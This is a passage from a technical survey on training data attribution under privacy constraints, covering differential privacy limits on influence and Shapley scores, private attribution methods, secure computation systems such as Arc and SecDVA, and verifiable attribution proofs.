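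Damping limits the magnification only loosely. With a Fisher matrix and damping λ, the inverse can lengthen a gradient by a factor of up to 1/λ. Typical values of λ run from 0.1 down to 0.001, so the maximum factor ranges from 10 to 1,000. A larger λ would tighten the limit, but Fu and colleagues say that the value that privacy requires rarely gives the most useful scores.

A developer might instead protect only the people whose records are at risk. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) considers whether this could replace a guarantee that holds for every dataset. This is difficult because removing the most vulnerable records can expose others that were safe before.

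### The clipping dilemma

If a score has no natural maximum, a developer can impose one by clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a chosen length. But no length works well when a few scores are far larger than the rest.

Suppose four documents have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10, and the developer clips the scores directly. A limit of 0.03 reduces the 10 to 0.03, so nobody can see that one document mattered hundreds of times more than the others. A limit of 10 preserves the difference, but the noise then averages at least 10 at ε = 1, which hides the three small scores and makes the large one unreliable.

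Fu and colleagues compared the estimated sensitivity of clipped influence scores with the scores' average size and found that the sensitivity was larger, even with tight clipping. Noise strong enough to protect one person would therefore obscure the scores of most documents.

Clipping works better in private training than in attribution because the training program adds up many clipped gradients before adding noise. For a batch of 1,000 documents, it adds noise only once per step, to the total. Attribution scores can't be combined this way because each document needs its own score.

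### Why averaging does not rescue Shapley values

Shapley values are averages over many training sets, which might make them more stable. Fu and colleagues tested this with a small fully connected network and the scikit-learn digits dataset, which has about 1,800 tiny images of handwritten digits. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest to measure accuracy. They estimated every training image's Shapley value, changed one label, and estimated the values again.

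| How the program sampled training sets | Largest change in any score, compared with the average score |
|---|---|
| Naive sampling of subsets | More than 100 times |
| Subsets of varying size, with each size equally likely | 4.9 times |
| Subsets of one fixed size | 1.0 times |
| Random orders | 4.6 times |
| Random orders, stopping early | 4.7 times |

At ε = 1, noise scaled to these changes would be at least as large as the average score. The true global sensitivity could be higher, because the researchers tried only one change to one dataset.

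However, some of the change in the scores may be unrelated to the label. Two sampled estimates differ even when the data is identical, and naive sampling is especially erratic, so the figure of 100 probably reflects sampling noise more than a loss of privacy. The largest change might also have been in the relabelled image's own score, which would matter if the scores were public, but not if each contributor saw only their own.

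Shapley values remain sensitive to changes in a single document even though they are averages. Each person affects only one term in an average of 1,000 incomes, but a document's Shapley value is averaged over all the orders in which documents can be added, and any other given document comes before it in half of them. Changing that other document can therefore alter half of the terms. The developer could limit how often the program uses each document, but that would leave fewer samples for estimating the other documents' values.

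### The cost of scoring every document

Each additional score released weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the basic rule, t releases with parameter ε each have a combined parameter of tε. A million scores at ε = 0.1 therefore have a combined parameter of 100,000, which gives no meaningful protection. To keep the total at 1, the developer would have to release each score at ε = 0.000001, adding noise with an average magnitude of a million times the score's global sensitivity.

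Dwork and Roth describe a tighter rule, under which the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases if a small δ is allowed. For a million scores, the noise would still be thousands of times the global sensitivity. A service that scored every document for every answer would also incur this privacy loss again with each new answer.

Giving each contributor only their own score reduces what any one person sees. But contributors can pool their scores, and one person can open many accounts, so the developer still has to count the combined privacy loss from all the scores. For one kind of score, *Threshold KNN-Shapley* describes how to keep this loss from growing with each score by adding noise once to a few shared statistics and calculating everyone's score from those.

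### Is the conflict structural?

Fu and colleagues call the failure of private influence scores "structural rather than algorithmic", meaning that no better formula or faster program would fix it. For attribution in general they are more cautious and call the conflict "potentially a structural contradiction". The argument needs three premises:

1. The score describes the effect of a single document.
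2. The people who see the score are people from whom the developer must hide that document.
3. The score measures something that one document can change a lot.

Publishing accurate scores for individual documents unavoidably conflicts with differential privacy, and this can be proved without a Hessian or sampling. Suppose a developer publicly flags a document when its effect on the model is large, and would flag it 5% of the time if it were not in the training set. Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the developer can flag it at most 5.5% of the time when it is in the set, however large its effect. At ε = 1 the limit is 13.6%, so a flag that was usually right would still break the guarantee.

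The conflict can disappear if any premise fails. Suppose a set contains about 1,000 numbers between 0 and 10, with a mean of 5, and its approximate size is public. The table compares three ways to release effects on the mean at ε = 0.1.

| What the developer releases | Effect | Most that one protected person can change it | Average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score of a single 10, to everyone | −0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
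| The score of a single 10, only to its owner | −0.005 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| The effect of 100 numbers that average 8, to everyone | −0.33 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The noise is 20 times the size of the public score but only 4% of the private one. The private score needs relatively little noise because its owner already knows their own number and nobody else can move the score much. Publishing all 1,000 scores would need at most about two and a half times the noise in the first row, because each person strongly affects only their own score. This is far less than the basic rule for adding up privacy losses suggests.

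Showing a score only to its owner does not protect other people's privacy if their data can change it a lot. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* proves that in an early version of nearest-neighbour Shapley values, one new record can change someone else's score by 1/(K(K + 1)), or 0.033 when K = 5, however large the dataset. The scores for one test item add up to at most 1, so with 1,000 records they average 0.001 or less. Noise at ε = 1 would be more than 30 times that average. Influence functions have a similar problem because their curvature term depends on everyone's data.

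Changing the measure of value can remove this sensitivity. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* does so by counting all neighbours within a fixed distance. On one dataset, its noisy scores detected mislabelled records with an AUC of 0.88 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.73 for the best noisy version of ordinary KNN-Shapley.

A more drastic change is to score a document against hypothetical datasets instead of the actual one. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) define a document's value as its average Shapley value over datasets drawn at random from the same source. They designed this for data markets, where a seller's price should still make sense when the buyer adds the document to a different dataset. If a developer can describe the source using public data alone, one contributor's score reveals nothing about the others, because their records aren't used to compute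 it.

But the score then describes what a document would typically add, not what it added to this model. In the earlier example, A would keep the same value whether or not its copy A′ was in the training set, so the developer could pay in full for both. If the developer has to estimate the source from private data, the scores again depend on other contributors. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that small changes in the source cause only small changes in value, but the proof assumes a kind of stability that neural networks may not have.

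Giving credit to groups is the simplest way to avoid the conflict. In the table, the group's effect is more than three times the noise, so everyone can see it, but no single member can change it much. A hospital could receive credit for 10,000 patients' records while the guarantee protected each patient. This would not hide the hospital's own participation. If the developer also has to protect the hospital, all of the hospital's records count as one record and the conflict returns.

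The choice of what counts as one record also affects people whose information appears in someone else's data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of a woman and her son who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Her health affects both answers, so it can affect the result up to twice as much as the guarantee for a single answer suggests. Similarly, a patient whose mother and brother are also in the hospital's records has less protection than the stated ε implies.

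## Attribution methods that satisfy differential privacy

A developer can protect other people's data by computing each contributor's attribution score only from that contributor's own document and numbers that already contain enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. These numbers can be a model's saved checkpoints or a few counts. From the score, the contributor learns no more about anyone else than they could from the noisy numbers alone.

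### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a model with this kind of noise is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It’s My Data Too*, set out what the training program does at each step:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every document the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient for each document in the batch.
3. Clip any gradient that is longer than a chosen length.
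4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise from a bell curve to every entry.
5. Adjust the parameters using the noisy average.

Clipping limits how much noise the program needs. For example, if the numbers are 2, 4, 4 and 10 and the output is 3 partway through training, the gradients are 2, −2, −2 and −14. They add up to −16, and removing the 10 would change that total by 14. If the program clips every gradient to a length of at most 4, the total is −6 and removing the 10 changes it by only 4. No number, however extreme, could change the total by more than 4, so noise with a standard deviation of a few times 4 can hide whether any one person's number was included.

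Random batches strengthen the guarantee, because nobody outside knows which documents a step used. If a step has privacy parameter ε₀ for the documents in its batch, and each document has a chance q of being in the batch, the parameter for the whole dataset is

ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)).

With ε₀ = 1 and q = 1%, the privacy loss per step is about 0.017. These losses add up over thousands of steps, and the developer chooses the noise to keep the total below a target.

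### TracIn from private checkpoints

The usual calculation of total privacy loss covers every checkpoint, as if the developer had published them all. Fu and colleagues point out that TracIn scores therefore add no privacy loss if each owner sees only the scores for their own document. TracIn computes these scores from the checkpoints, the learning rates, the owner's document and a test document. Calculations on a differentially private output keep its guarantee, and the owner already knows their own document.

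The developer can therefore answer any number of such requests without adding noise or weakening the guarantee. Contributors gain nothing by pooling their scores, because they could have calculated those scores from the checkpoints and their own documents.

A TracIn score from a model trained with differential privacy can't prove in an audit that the developer used a particular document. The training limits each document's effect on the checkpoints, so the document's owner would be about as likely to get any given score if the developer had never used it. A payment scheme would therefore need a separate record of who contributed.

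The test document must also be public or belong to the person asking. Fu and colleagues give the example of a hospital that supplies a private test set. Each score would reveal something about the gradients of the hospital's records, and DP-SGD did not protect those records because the model never trained on them.

Few other gradient methods satisfy differential privacy. The corrected version of In-Run Data Shapley uses the sum of the raw gradients in a batch, but Fu and colleagues replace that sum with the change between two successive checkpoints, which already contains the noise from private training. Private training doesn't protect the scores that influence functions, TRAK and SOURCE produce, because these methods use the private documents again to compute their curvature terms. A developer could estimate the curvature from public data instead, but nobody knows whether that would give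 accurate scores for unusual documents.

Using intermediate checkpoints can also mean giving up a stronger privacy guarantee. Some newer analyses prove one for the same amount of noise if the developer keeps those checkpoints secret and releases only the final model. The developer could keep that guarantee by calculating TracIn from the final model alone, but the scores would then miss the effects documents had earlier in training.

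### Why private checkpoints don't protect a published list

The argument fails for central release because the owner's document is private from everyone else. Suppose DP-SGD produces a checkpoint with an output of 5.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the test number is 6. The gradients are −1 for the test number and −9 for the 10, so the TracIn score of the 10 is 0.1 × (−1) × (−9) = 0.9. If the developer publishes that score, anyone who knows the other values can work out the gradient of −9, and from it the number 10. The noise in the checkpoint doesn't protect the number, because the reader knows the checkpoint exactly.

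A single score reveals much less about a long document in a large model. But someone who has a copy of the document could calculate its score from the checkpoints and look for it in the published list. A match to many decimal places would show that the document was in the training set.

### How much the noise changes the scores

Fu and colleagues tested these scores on their 600,000-parameter image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each test image in a random sample, they listed the 100 highest-scoring training images. They compared the lists from privately trained models with those from a model trained with clipping but no noise.

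| ε | Overlap for TracIn | Overlap for the corrected In-Run Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52.2% | 39.3% |
| 7 | 46.1% | 41.1% |
| 4 | 47.1% | 40.6% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 0.2%. The private scores therefore keep a good deal of information. But if a developer paid the owners of the top 100 images, about half the payments would go to different people.

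Privacy noise may not explain all of that difference. The overlap hardly changed between ε = 68, which guarantees practically nothing, and ε = 4. Two training runs without noise can also produce different rankings, and the experiment doesn't show how much those rankings would have overlapped. Even ε = 4 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one person's record to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 55.

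The same classifier's scores remained good at finding mislabelled images. This is easier than reproducing a top-100 list because a ranking by self-influence only has to put most of a large group of mislabelled images above most of the correctly labelled ones, and the order within each group doesn't matter.

### Scores from three noisy counts

*Threshold KNN-Shapley* gets its privacy from a simpler model rather than private training. In ordinary KNN-Shapley, adding one item can push another out of the K nearest. The threshold version counts every item within a fixed distance of the test item as a neighbour, so adding one item doesn't affect whether another is a neighbour.

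Each owner's Shapley value depends on their own item and three counts of the other items: how many there are, how many are neighbours of the test item, and how many of those neighbours have the correct label. Adding or removing one person's item changes each count by at most 1, so the developer needs to add only a little noise to the counts before calculating every owner's Shapley value from them.

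The paper's formula for the score simplifies. Let m be the number of neighbours including the owner's item, p the number of other neighbours with the correct label, and C the number of possible labels. Let y be 1 if the owner's item has the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. An item outside the fixed distance gets zero. An item inside it, with at least one other neighbour, gets

(H_m − 1) × [y/m − p/(m(m − 1))] + (y − 1/C)/m,

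where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The total number of items cancels out, because items outside the fixed distance add nothing to any training set. A developer who used this simpler version could protect two counts instead of three, with about 18% less noise.

Suppose there are two possible labels and a test item has 100 neighbours, 80 of them with the correct label. Each correctly labelled neighbour gets a value of 0.0135, and each incorrectly labelled one gets −0.0388. These values add up to 0.3, the difference between the classifier's score of 0.8 and the 0.5 it would get by guessing.

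With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 7.5 for each count. If the noise changes the count of 100 to 108 and the count of 80 to 74, correct neighbours get 0.0172 and incorrect ones get −0.0319, so the sizes change but the signs still show who helped.

The same noise would obscure the score of someone whose item has only two or three neighbours. The method protects people with unusual records partly by making their scores unreliable, though these people may benefit most from accurate scores.

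### Contributors who pool their scores

The developer adds noise only once, to the counts for the full dataset, because colluding contributors could average away noise drawn separately for each score. To compute a contributor's score, the developer subtracts that contributor's item from the noisy counts and applies the formula.

The resulting guarantee is called joint differential privacy. It requires that, for each contributor, everything the developer tells all the other contributors is differentially private with respect to that contributor's data. Ann's own score can depend on her data to any extent, but everyone else's scores can depend on it only slightly.

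Colluding contributors know their own items and what they can infer about the noisy counts from their scores. They could compute all of those scores from the noisy counts, so they learn nothing more about an outsider by adding another member to the group. The same is true of one person who submits many items under different names.

However, the counts apply to only one test item. A developer who scores contributors on 100 test items needs a new set of noisy counts for each, and the privacy losses add up.

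The researchers also repeated the membership attack against the version with noise. The attack had reached an AUC of 0.80 against the version without noise, but with ε at 0.5 or 1, its AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.58 on nine datasets, about what guessing would produce with so few records. A stronger attack might do somewhat better, but the privacy guarantee limits how much.

### Accuracy, and which model the scores describe

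To test whether the noisy scores were still useful, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in several datasets and looked for low-scoring items. The table shows the AUC for finding the mislabelled items. All the noisy scores use ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Threshold version, no noise | Threshold version, noisy | Ordinary KNN-Shapley, noisy | Ordinary KNN-Shapley, noisy, with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
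| 2dPlanes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Phoneme | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| CPU | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

On 2dPlanes, adding noise only slightly worsened the threshold version's results, but it left the ordinary version no better than guessing. Part of that gap arises because the noisy threshold version calculates its counts from a random 1% of the data, which reduces the noise it needs for the same reason that random batches help DP-SGD. The last column, which shows the ordinary version with sampling, is therefore the fairer comparison. Sampling also made the ordinary version take about 30 times as long to run.

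The scores were worse at finding items with corrupted features than items with wrong labels. At ε = 0.1, the threshold version's AUC for finding corrupted features was 0.69, 0.65 and 0.81 on the same three datasets.

The bigger limitation is that these scores describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is usually not the model the developer sells. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* argues in partial defence that, under certain conditions, nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows. That may justify using the scores as a rough guide to data quality, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring document had a large effect on a particular neural network.

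For images and text, the method also needs a model that turns each item into an embedding. The guarantee assumes this model is public. If the developer trained it on the contributors' own data, the embeddings could leak information that the noisy counts don't protect.

### A private estimate of the Shapley value

In *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate Shapley values privately for models that must be trained, such as logistic regression. They rely on diminishing returns. If adding a document to a training set of k documents never changes the model's usefulness by more than c/k, for some constant c, then most of the document's effect can be measured with small training sets.

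The program tests a document mainly on small sets. The number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the set's size, so the program samples sets of one document 100 times as often as sets of ten. It averages the document's marginal contributions and adds noise from a Laplace distribution to the result. Because most sets are small, a given set is unlikely to contain any particular other person's document, so the program needs less noise.

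The private scores kept much of the original order. At ε = 1, they had a rank correlation of 0.61 on census records and 0.89 on diabetes records with the program's scores before noise was added. Removing the highest-scoring records reduced a classifier's accuracy faster than removing random ones.

The privacy guarantee depends on uniform stability, the assumption that removing any one document from any training set changes the loss on any test item by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the training set grows. Watson and colleagues cite proofs that the assumption holds for some methods, including logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover neural networks.

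*Threshold KNN-Shapley* argues that nobody can verify the assumption for neural networks, and questions whether it holds for logistic regression trained in random batches with early stopping. A false assumption would break the privacy guarantee as well as make the scores less accurate. DP-SGD avoids this problem by clipping the gradients to enforce a limit.

Uniform stability is also least plausible for the contributors who matter most. It means that removing any one document barely changes the loss on any question, but if only one document in a million describes a rare disease, removing it could greatly increase the loss on a question about that disease.

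The theoretical accuracy guarantee is also weak for large datasets. If marginal contributions are at most c/k, no document among 100,000 can have a Shapley value much above 0.00012c. Suppose the program's error is allowed to exceed 0.1c with a probability of 5%. Any other document then has at most about a 9% chance of being used, which is good for privacy, but the permitted error is more than 800 times the largest possible Shapley value. If the error is made small enough to compare documents, the theorem no longer guarantees that the program leaves any of them out.

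Fu and colleagues also criticize the estimator for performing in practice about as well as naive random sampling, which converges slowly. The privacy guarantee covers only one score and weakens with each additional one, so colluding contributors can learn more from the scores than from shared noisy counts.

### Crediting a few works and limiting the rest

A different approach protects some contributors less than others. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) allows an algorithm to depend heavily on a few works if it credits them, but requires it to be almost insensitive to each of the others. This is based on a principle from scholarship and copyright that someone who doesn't credit an earlier work should have been able to produce their own without knowing the earlier one.

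In their definition, an algorithm M receives a set of works S and produces an output together with a list R of the works it credits. For every S and every work z in it, one of two things must be true:

- M always credits z.
- When M does not credit z, its results are (ε, δ)-close to those it would give if z were missing from S.

"Close" has the same meaning as in differential privacy, so an algorithm that credits nobody must be differentially private in the ordinary sense.

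A program that outputs the largest number in a set and credits it meets this definition with ε and δ both zero. Given 2, 4, 4 and 10, it outputs and credits 10, and removing any other number changes neither the output nor the credit. A program that outputs the mean would have to credit all four numbers, because each affects the result.

The main theorem shows that crediting a few examples is enough for a wide range of learning problems, in which an algorithm learns a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples and some rule in a known class fits the data perfectly. How hard the class is to learn depends on its VC dimension, d, the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a plane, d is 3.

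Suppose the algorithm should have an error rate of at most α, with a probability of at least 1 − β. Livni and colleagues prove that it can achieve this, with ε = δ = 0, from

n = O((d log(d/α) + d log(1/β))/α)

examples while crediting only O(d log n) of them. Here O means "up to a constant factor". If d is 3 and n is a million, d log n is about 41. The proof uses a variant of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple rules and concentrates on examples that the earlier ones got wrong. The researchers leave open whether the number of credited examples has to grow with n at all.

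A short list of credits would make payment easier but could be unfair. If two people supplied the 10, the program could credit either one and ignore the other, because removing the uncredited copy changes nothing. Leave-one-out scores have the same problem with duplicates, except that here one of the two owners gets all the credit.

The definition also gives no privacy to the people the algorithm credits. The algorithm chooses them only after seeing the data, so contributors can't know for certain in advance whether their work will stay private. The developer could ask for volunteers before training and treat everyone else's work as private, but the volunteers might not have the most useful works.

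Livni and colleagues also consider a stricter version in which the choice of whom to credit must itself be differentially private. If 10% of the works are useful and ε is 1, with δ negligible, no private selection can raise the expected share of useful works among those it selects above about 23%.

They prove that this stricter version also gives little help with learning. If a class of rules cannot be learned with ordinary differential privacy, the number of credited examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/α. An algorithm with about d times that many public examples could learn the rule without any private data.

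These theorems concern classification, and no experiment tests them on a language model. Nobody knows whether a chatbot could write a useful answer while depending on only a few dozen works.

### Documents with several contributors

All of these guarantees require a rule for deciding whose data a document is. An email that says "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well" is about its recipient, but a developer might treat it as belonging only to the sender. If several friends had written about the surgery, protecting each sender's messages would then leave the recipient's surgery exposed.

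Ganesh and colleagues link each document to everyone it involves. Their privacy guarantee covers any two datasets that have the same links between people and documents and differ only in the contents of documents involving one person. Training on either dataset must be almost equally likely to produce any given model. A developer could then tell a person that the model would be much the same if every email they ever sent or received had contained different text.

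This protects the contents of Bob's emails but not who wrote to whom. A stronger definition would also require hiding whether Bob was in the dataset. Ganesh and colleagues know of no method that meets that definition and could train even a modest-sized model.

One method limits each person to k documents and then runs DP-SGD with enough noise to hide any k documents at once. If each document had one contributor, the developer could keep up to k from each person. But a shared document counts toward the limit of every contributor, and no known fast algorithm always finds the largest set of documents that respects everyone's limit. The developer instead sorts the documents by number of contributors and goes through the list, keeping each document unless one of its contributors has already reached the limit.

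They tested this on the abstracts of about 1.7 million scientific papers, treating each abstract as belonging to all of the paper's authors.

| Limit per author | Abstracts kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 78% |
| 3 | 475,831 | 72% |

A better selection method would hardly help. The researchers used much more computation to find the largest possible sets, which were only about 1.3% bigger. The losses come from the limit itself, because many authors have written more than two or three papers and each paper usually has several authors.

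The selection also discards abstracts with more authors first, although these turned out to be better training data. When Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, the selected abstracts gave noticeably worse results than a random set of the same size with the same noise. The difference was at least as large as the effect of dividing ε by 1.4.

Repeating some of the remaining abstracts recovered part of the loss. With a limit of two per author, this increased the training set from 370,019 to 442,902 examples. The larger set needed less noise and gave better results at every privacy level tested.

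Discarded documents complicate payment by attribution because they get TracIn scores despite having no effect on the model. A scientist with 100 papers might have two in the training set and receive scores for all 100. The developer would have to decide whether to pay for the two that affected the model or for all 100 that the scientist made available. Telling the scientist which two the developer used would not weaken the guarantee, because it chose them without looking at their contents. But this could reveal something about co-authors' other papers, because the co-authors' limits also affected the choice.

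## Secure computation, checkable results and group-level reports

Differential privacy limits what contributors learn from one another's scores, but the developer who adds the noise still sees every document. Rival banks or hospitals may refuse to take part on those terms. Secure multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data.

### What secure computation hides

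The basic technique splits each number into random-looking pieces that add up to it. Suppose the contributor of the 10 in the four-number set splits it into 37, −52 and 25 and sends one piece to each of three servers. The other contributors do the same with 2, 4 and 4. Each server adds up its four pieces and publishes only the total. The three totals add up to 20, so everyone learns that the mean is 5, although no server has seen any of the four numbers. Multiplication takes much longer than addition because the servers have to exchange messages, and training a neural network involves an enormous number of multiplications.

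The output can still expose a contributor, because the people who supplied the 2 and the two 4s can together subtract their numbers from 20 to recover the 10. Secure computation hides the inputs and the intermediate steps, while differential privacy limits what the output reveals about any one person. A developer can use both, for example by having the servers calculate the counts behind a private nearest-neighbour score and add the noise before revealing anything. Nobody would then see the documents or the exact counts.

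### Auditing with Arc

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, use secure computation for audits. Their system, Arc, lets a customer who has received an answer from a model find out which training data affected it. The main difficulty is that a data owner could supply one dataset for training and a more innocent one for the audit. Arc prevents this with commitments, short codes that fix a dataset without revealing it. The process has five steps:

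1. Each data owner publishes a commitment to their dataset and sends the data to the servers in pieces. The servers check that the pieces match the commitment.
2. The servers train the model together and produce a signed receipt that links it to all the commitments. The model's owner receives the model and the receipt.
3. When a customer asks a question, the servers compute the answer and extend the receipt to cover both.
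4. If the customer requests an audit, the customer, the model's owner and the data owners submit their inputs again. The servers check each input against the receipt and can identify anyone who changed theirs.
5. The servers compute the audit result and reveal it only to the customer.

The check treats a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. The dataset 2, 4, 4, 10 becomes 2x + 4x² + 4x³ + 10x⁴. The servers choose a random value of x after the owner has committed to the data. If x is 3, the polynomial equals 960. An owner who had changed the 10 to a 9 would get 879, which would not match the commitment. The polynomials for two different datasets can agree at only a few values of x, and in Arc the servers choose x from so many possibilities that a cheating owner would almost certainly be caught. The owner also adds a secret random number to the result, so the value the servers see reveals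 nothing about the data.

Arc offers two kinds of attribution. Sample attribution calculates a nearest-neighbour Shapley value for every training example, using the model's internal representations to measure distance. Lycklama and colleagues considered influence functions too demanding to run under secure computation. Party attribution tests each data owner's examples as a group. The servers briefly retrain the model to be uncertain about one owner's examples, then measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the disputed answer. They repeat this for each owner and flag any for whom the effect is unusually large.

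The table shows how long training took with three servers on a fast local network. The times that allow for a cheating server are estimates from shorter runs.

| Task | Parameters | Training if all servers follow the rules | Training if a server may cheat | Time added by Arc's checks if a server may cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census records | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 14.4 seconds |
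| Recognising handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 14.6 hours | 3.9 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 3.9 million | 15.2 hours | 5.3 days | 13.3 minutes |
| Reading comprehension | 85 million | 5.4 days | 4.2 weeks | 28.9 minutes |

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and the reading task used only one pass over 2,500 examples. Arc's checks add little time and a customer's receipt takes up 720 bytes, but the secure training is an obstacle because it is slow. With the longer delays between distant servers, training the photograph classifier would take about 11 months if a server might cheat. A developer can instead train normally and provide a cryptographic proof that the model came from the committed data, but then the computers that do the training see the data.

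The timed audits included sample attribution but not party attribution. For sample attribution, the servers have to run every training example through the model, though they can reuse most of that work in later audits.

Lycklama and colleagues warn that anyone choosing an audit function should consider what its output reveals. Sample attribution gives the customer a numbered list of values covering the whole training set. If the customer can tell from the numbering who supplied each example, they learn which hospital holds the records most similar to their query. Party attribution reveals less because it names only the owners it flags. Arc accepts audit requests only for answers the model gave, but this doesn't stop a customer from asking the model about a particular patient and requesting an audit of the answer.

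### Pricing data before a sale

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies secure computation to data sales. A buyer wants to know how much a seller's dataset would improve a model, but the seller won't show the data before the sale, and the buyer won't share the model or the test data. SecDVA avoids training by estimating how the seller's data and the buyer's test data would each shift the model's parameters, and how similar the directions of the two shifts are. The trading platform supplies random numbers for the calculation, and both sides have to trust it not to collude with the other.

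SecDVA's commitment check takes about 2 milliseconds for a 32-megabyte dataset, compared with 119 seconds for a hash-based check in an earlier system. But valuing one batch of 32 images for a small image model took about 2 hours 23 minutes and 6,674 gigabytes of communication, even though the researchers limited their calculations to the model's last attention layer. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 images would take about a month on the single processor thread they used, though more processors would shorten this. SecDVA values a dataset before training and can't explain a model's answer afterwards, so it doesn't replace Arc.

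In tests without encryption, SecDVA's values correlated with a reference measure at 0.825 to 0.971. That measure estimates how similar two tasks are, so the tests don't show how well SecDVA predicts the improvement from training on the data.

The final value can also leak information. A buyer who used one patient's record as the test data might infer from a high value that the seller had that record or a very similar one. The platform could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of varied test records, but it would have to check those records without seeing them.

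### Checking that the scores are good

Arc can show that the servers ran the agreed calculation on the right data, but not that the calculation produced accurate scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a way to check accuracy. A developer with plenty of computing power gives a list of scores to a verifier who has much less. As with datamodels, the scores should predict how the model would behave after training on random subsets of the data.

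The verifier could train a few models on random subsets and measure the error of the predictions, but that wouldn't show whether better scores exist. In the earlier example with A, A′ and B, the best linear formula's predictions are all off by 1.5, so its mean squared error is 2.25. A developer who pays by weight could halve its payments by halving every weight. If the developer also adjusted the constant in the formula, the error would rise only to 3.94. A verifier who measured 3.94 wouldn't know whether the developer had cheated or no linear formula could do better.

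The verifier therefore needs to know the lowest error that any list of scores could achieve. A 2022 method by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues estimates this without finding the best scores. It trains models on pairs of random subsets, multiplies the two outputs, and averages the products. In the example, the average product is 36 if the subsets are chosen independently and 45 if they are identical. In between, it follows the curve

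36 + 6.75ρ + 2.25ρ²,

where ρ runs from 0 for independent subsets to 1 for identical ones. The 6.75 comes from the documents' separate effects, which scores can capture. The 2.25 comes from the overlap between A and A′, which separate scores can't capture, so it equals the lowest possible error.

This estimate requires many training runs, so Karchmer and colleagues have the developer do most of them. Let ε be the extra error the verifier will tolerate.

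1. The verifier sends the developer a list of random subsets, with the random starting point for each training run. The number of subsets grows in proportion to 1/ε³. The verifier secretly marks some of them for checking, in proportion to 1/ε².
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns all the models, together with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier repeats the marked training runs and rejects the scores if any model doesn't match.
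4. The verifier uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains new models to measure the error of the submitted scores. If the second figure is too far above the first, the verifier rejects the scores.

A developer who falsifies many models will probably fail the spot checks, and one who falsifies only a few can't change the estimate of the lowest error by much. Karchmer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the verifier accepts the best possible scores and rejects any whose error is more than ε above the minimum, even if a dishonest developer has unlimited computing power. An honest developer who used a fast approximation could still fail if its scores were too inaccurate. This may well happen, because current methods predict retraining poorly on large models.

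The verifier trains the same number of models whatever the size of the dataset, but each run takes longer with more data. The verifier also needs the training set and the developer's training procedure. A regulator or hired auditor might have both, but an individual author would not. Contributors would be trusting both the verifier and the developer with their documents.

The guarantee also covers the average error, not the error in each person's score. Suppose the model's output lies between −1 and 1, and each of a million documents has a positive or negative effect of 0.0001. Replacing every score with zero would raise the error by only 0.0025. If ε were 0.01, those zero scores could pass the check, and nobody would be paid. To catch this, the verifier would need an ε below 0.0025, and therefore at least 16 times as many training runs. The method is better suited to checking scores for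 a few large contributors than for millions of documents.

### What outsiders can calculate themselves

An outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a substitute and use it to calculate attribution scores. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this using TRAK in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They measured how well each substitute's scores predicted the target model's behaviour after retraining on 50 random subsets.

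| Target model | Substitute | Size compared with target | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Smaller ResNet-9 | 25% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Tiny ResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 image classifier | Simple fully connected network | 4% | 0.05 |
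| GPT-2 | Same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Very small GPT-2 type | 3% | 0.10 |

It mattered more for a substitute model to be similar to the target in design than in size. Being able to query the target helped surprisingly little, since training substitutes to imitate its outputs hardly improved the attribution scores. This may be because two models can give similar answers and still have very different gradients.

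An outsider may not need to train a substitute. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, scores calculated on the public GPT-2 model did slightly better (0.18) than scores calculated on the fine-tuned model (0.16).

All of these tests assume that the outsider has the whole training set. Zhang and colleagues point to growing legal pressure for transparency, but the European Union's AI Act requires only a public summary of the training data, which isn't enough to train a substitute model. For models with public training data, such as OLMo, a well-equipped outsider could estimate the scores, so a developer would gain little privacy by withholding them. If the data is private, an outsider who has only their own document still has to rely on membership tests.

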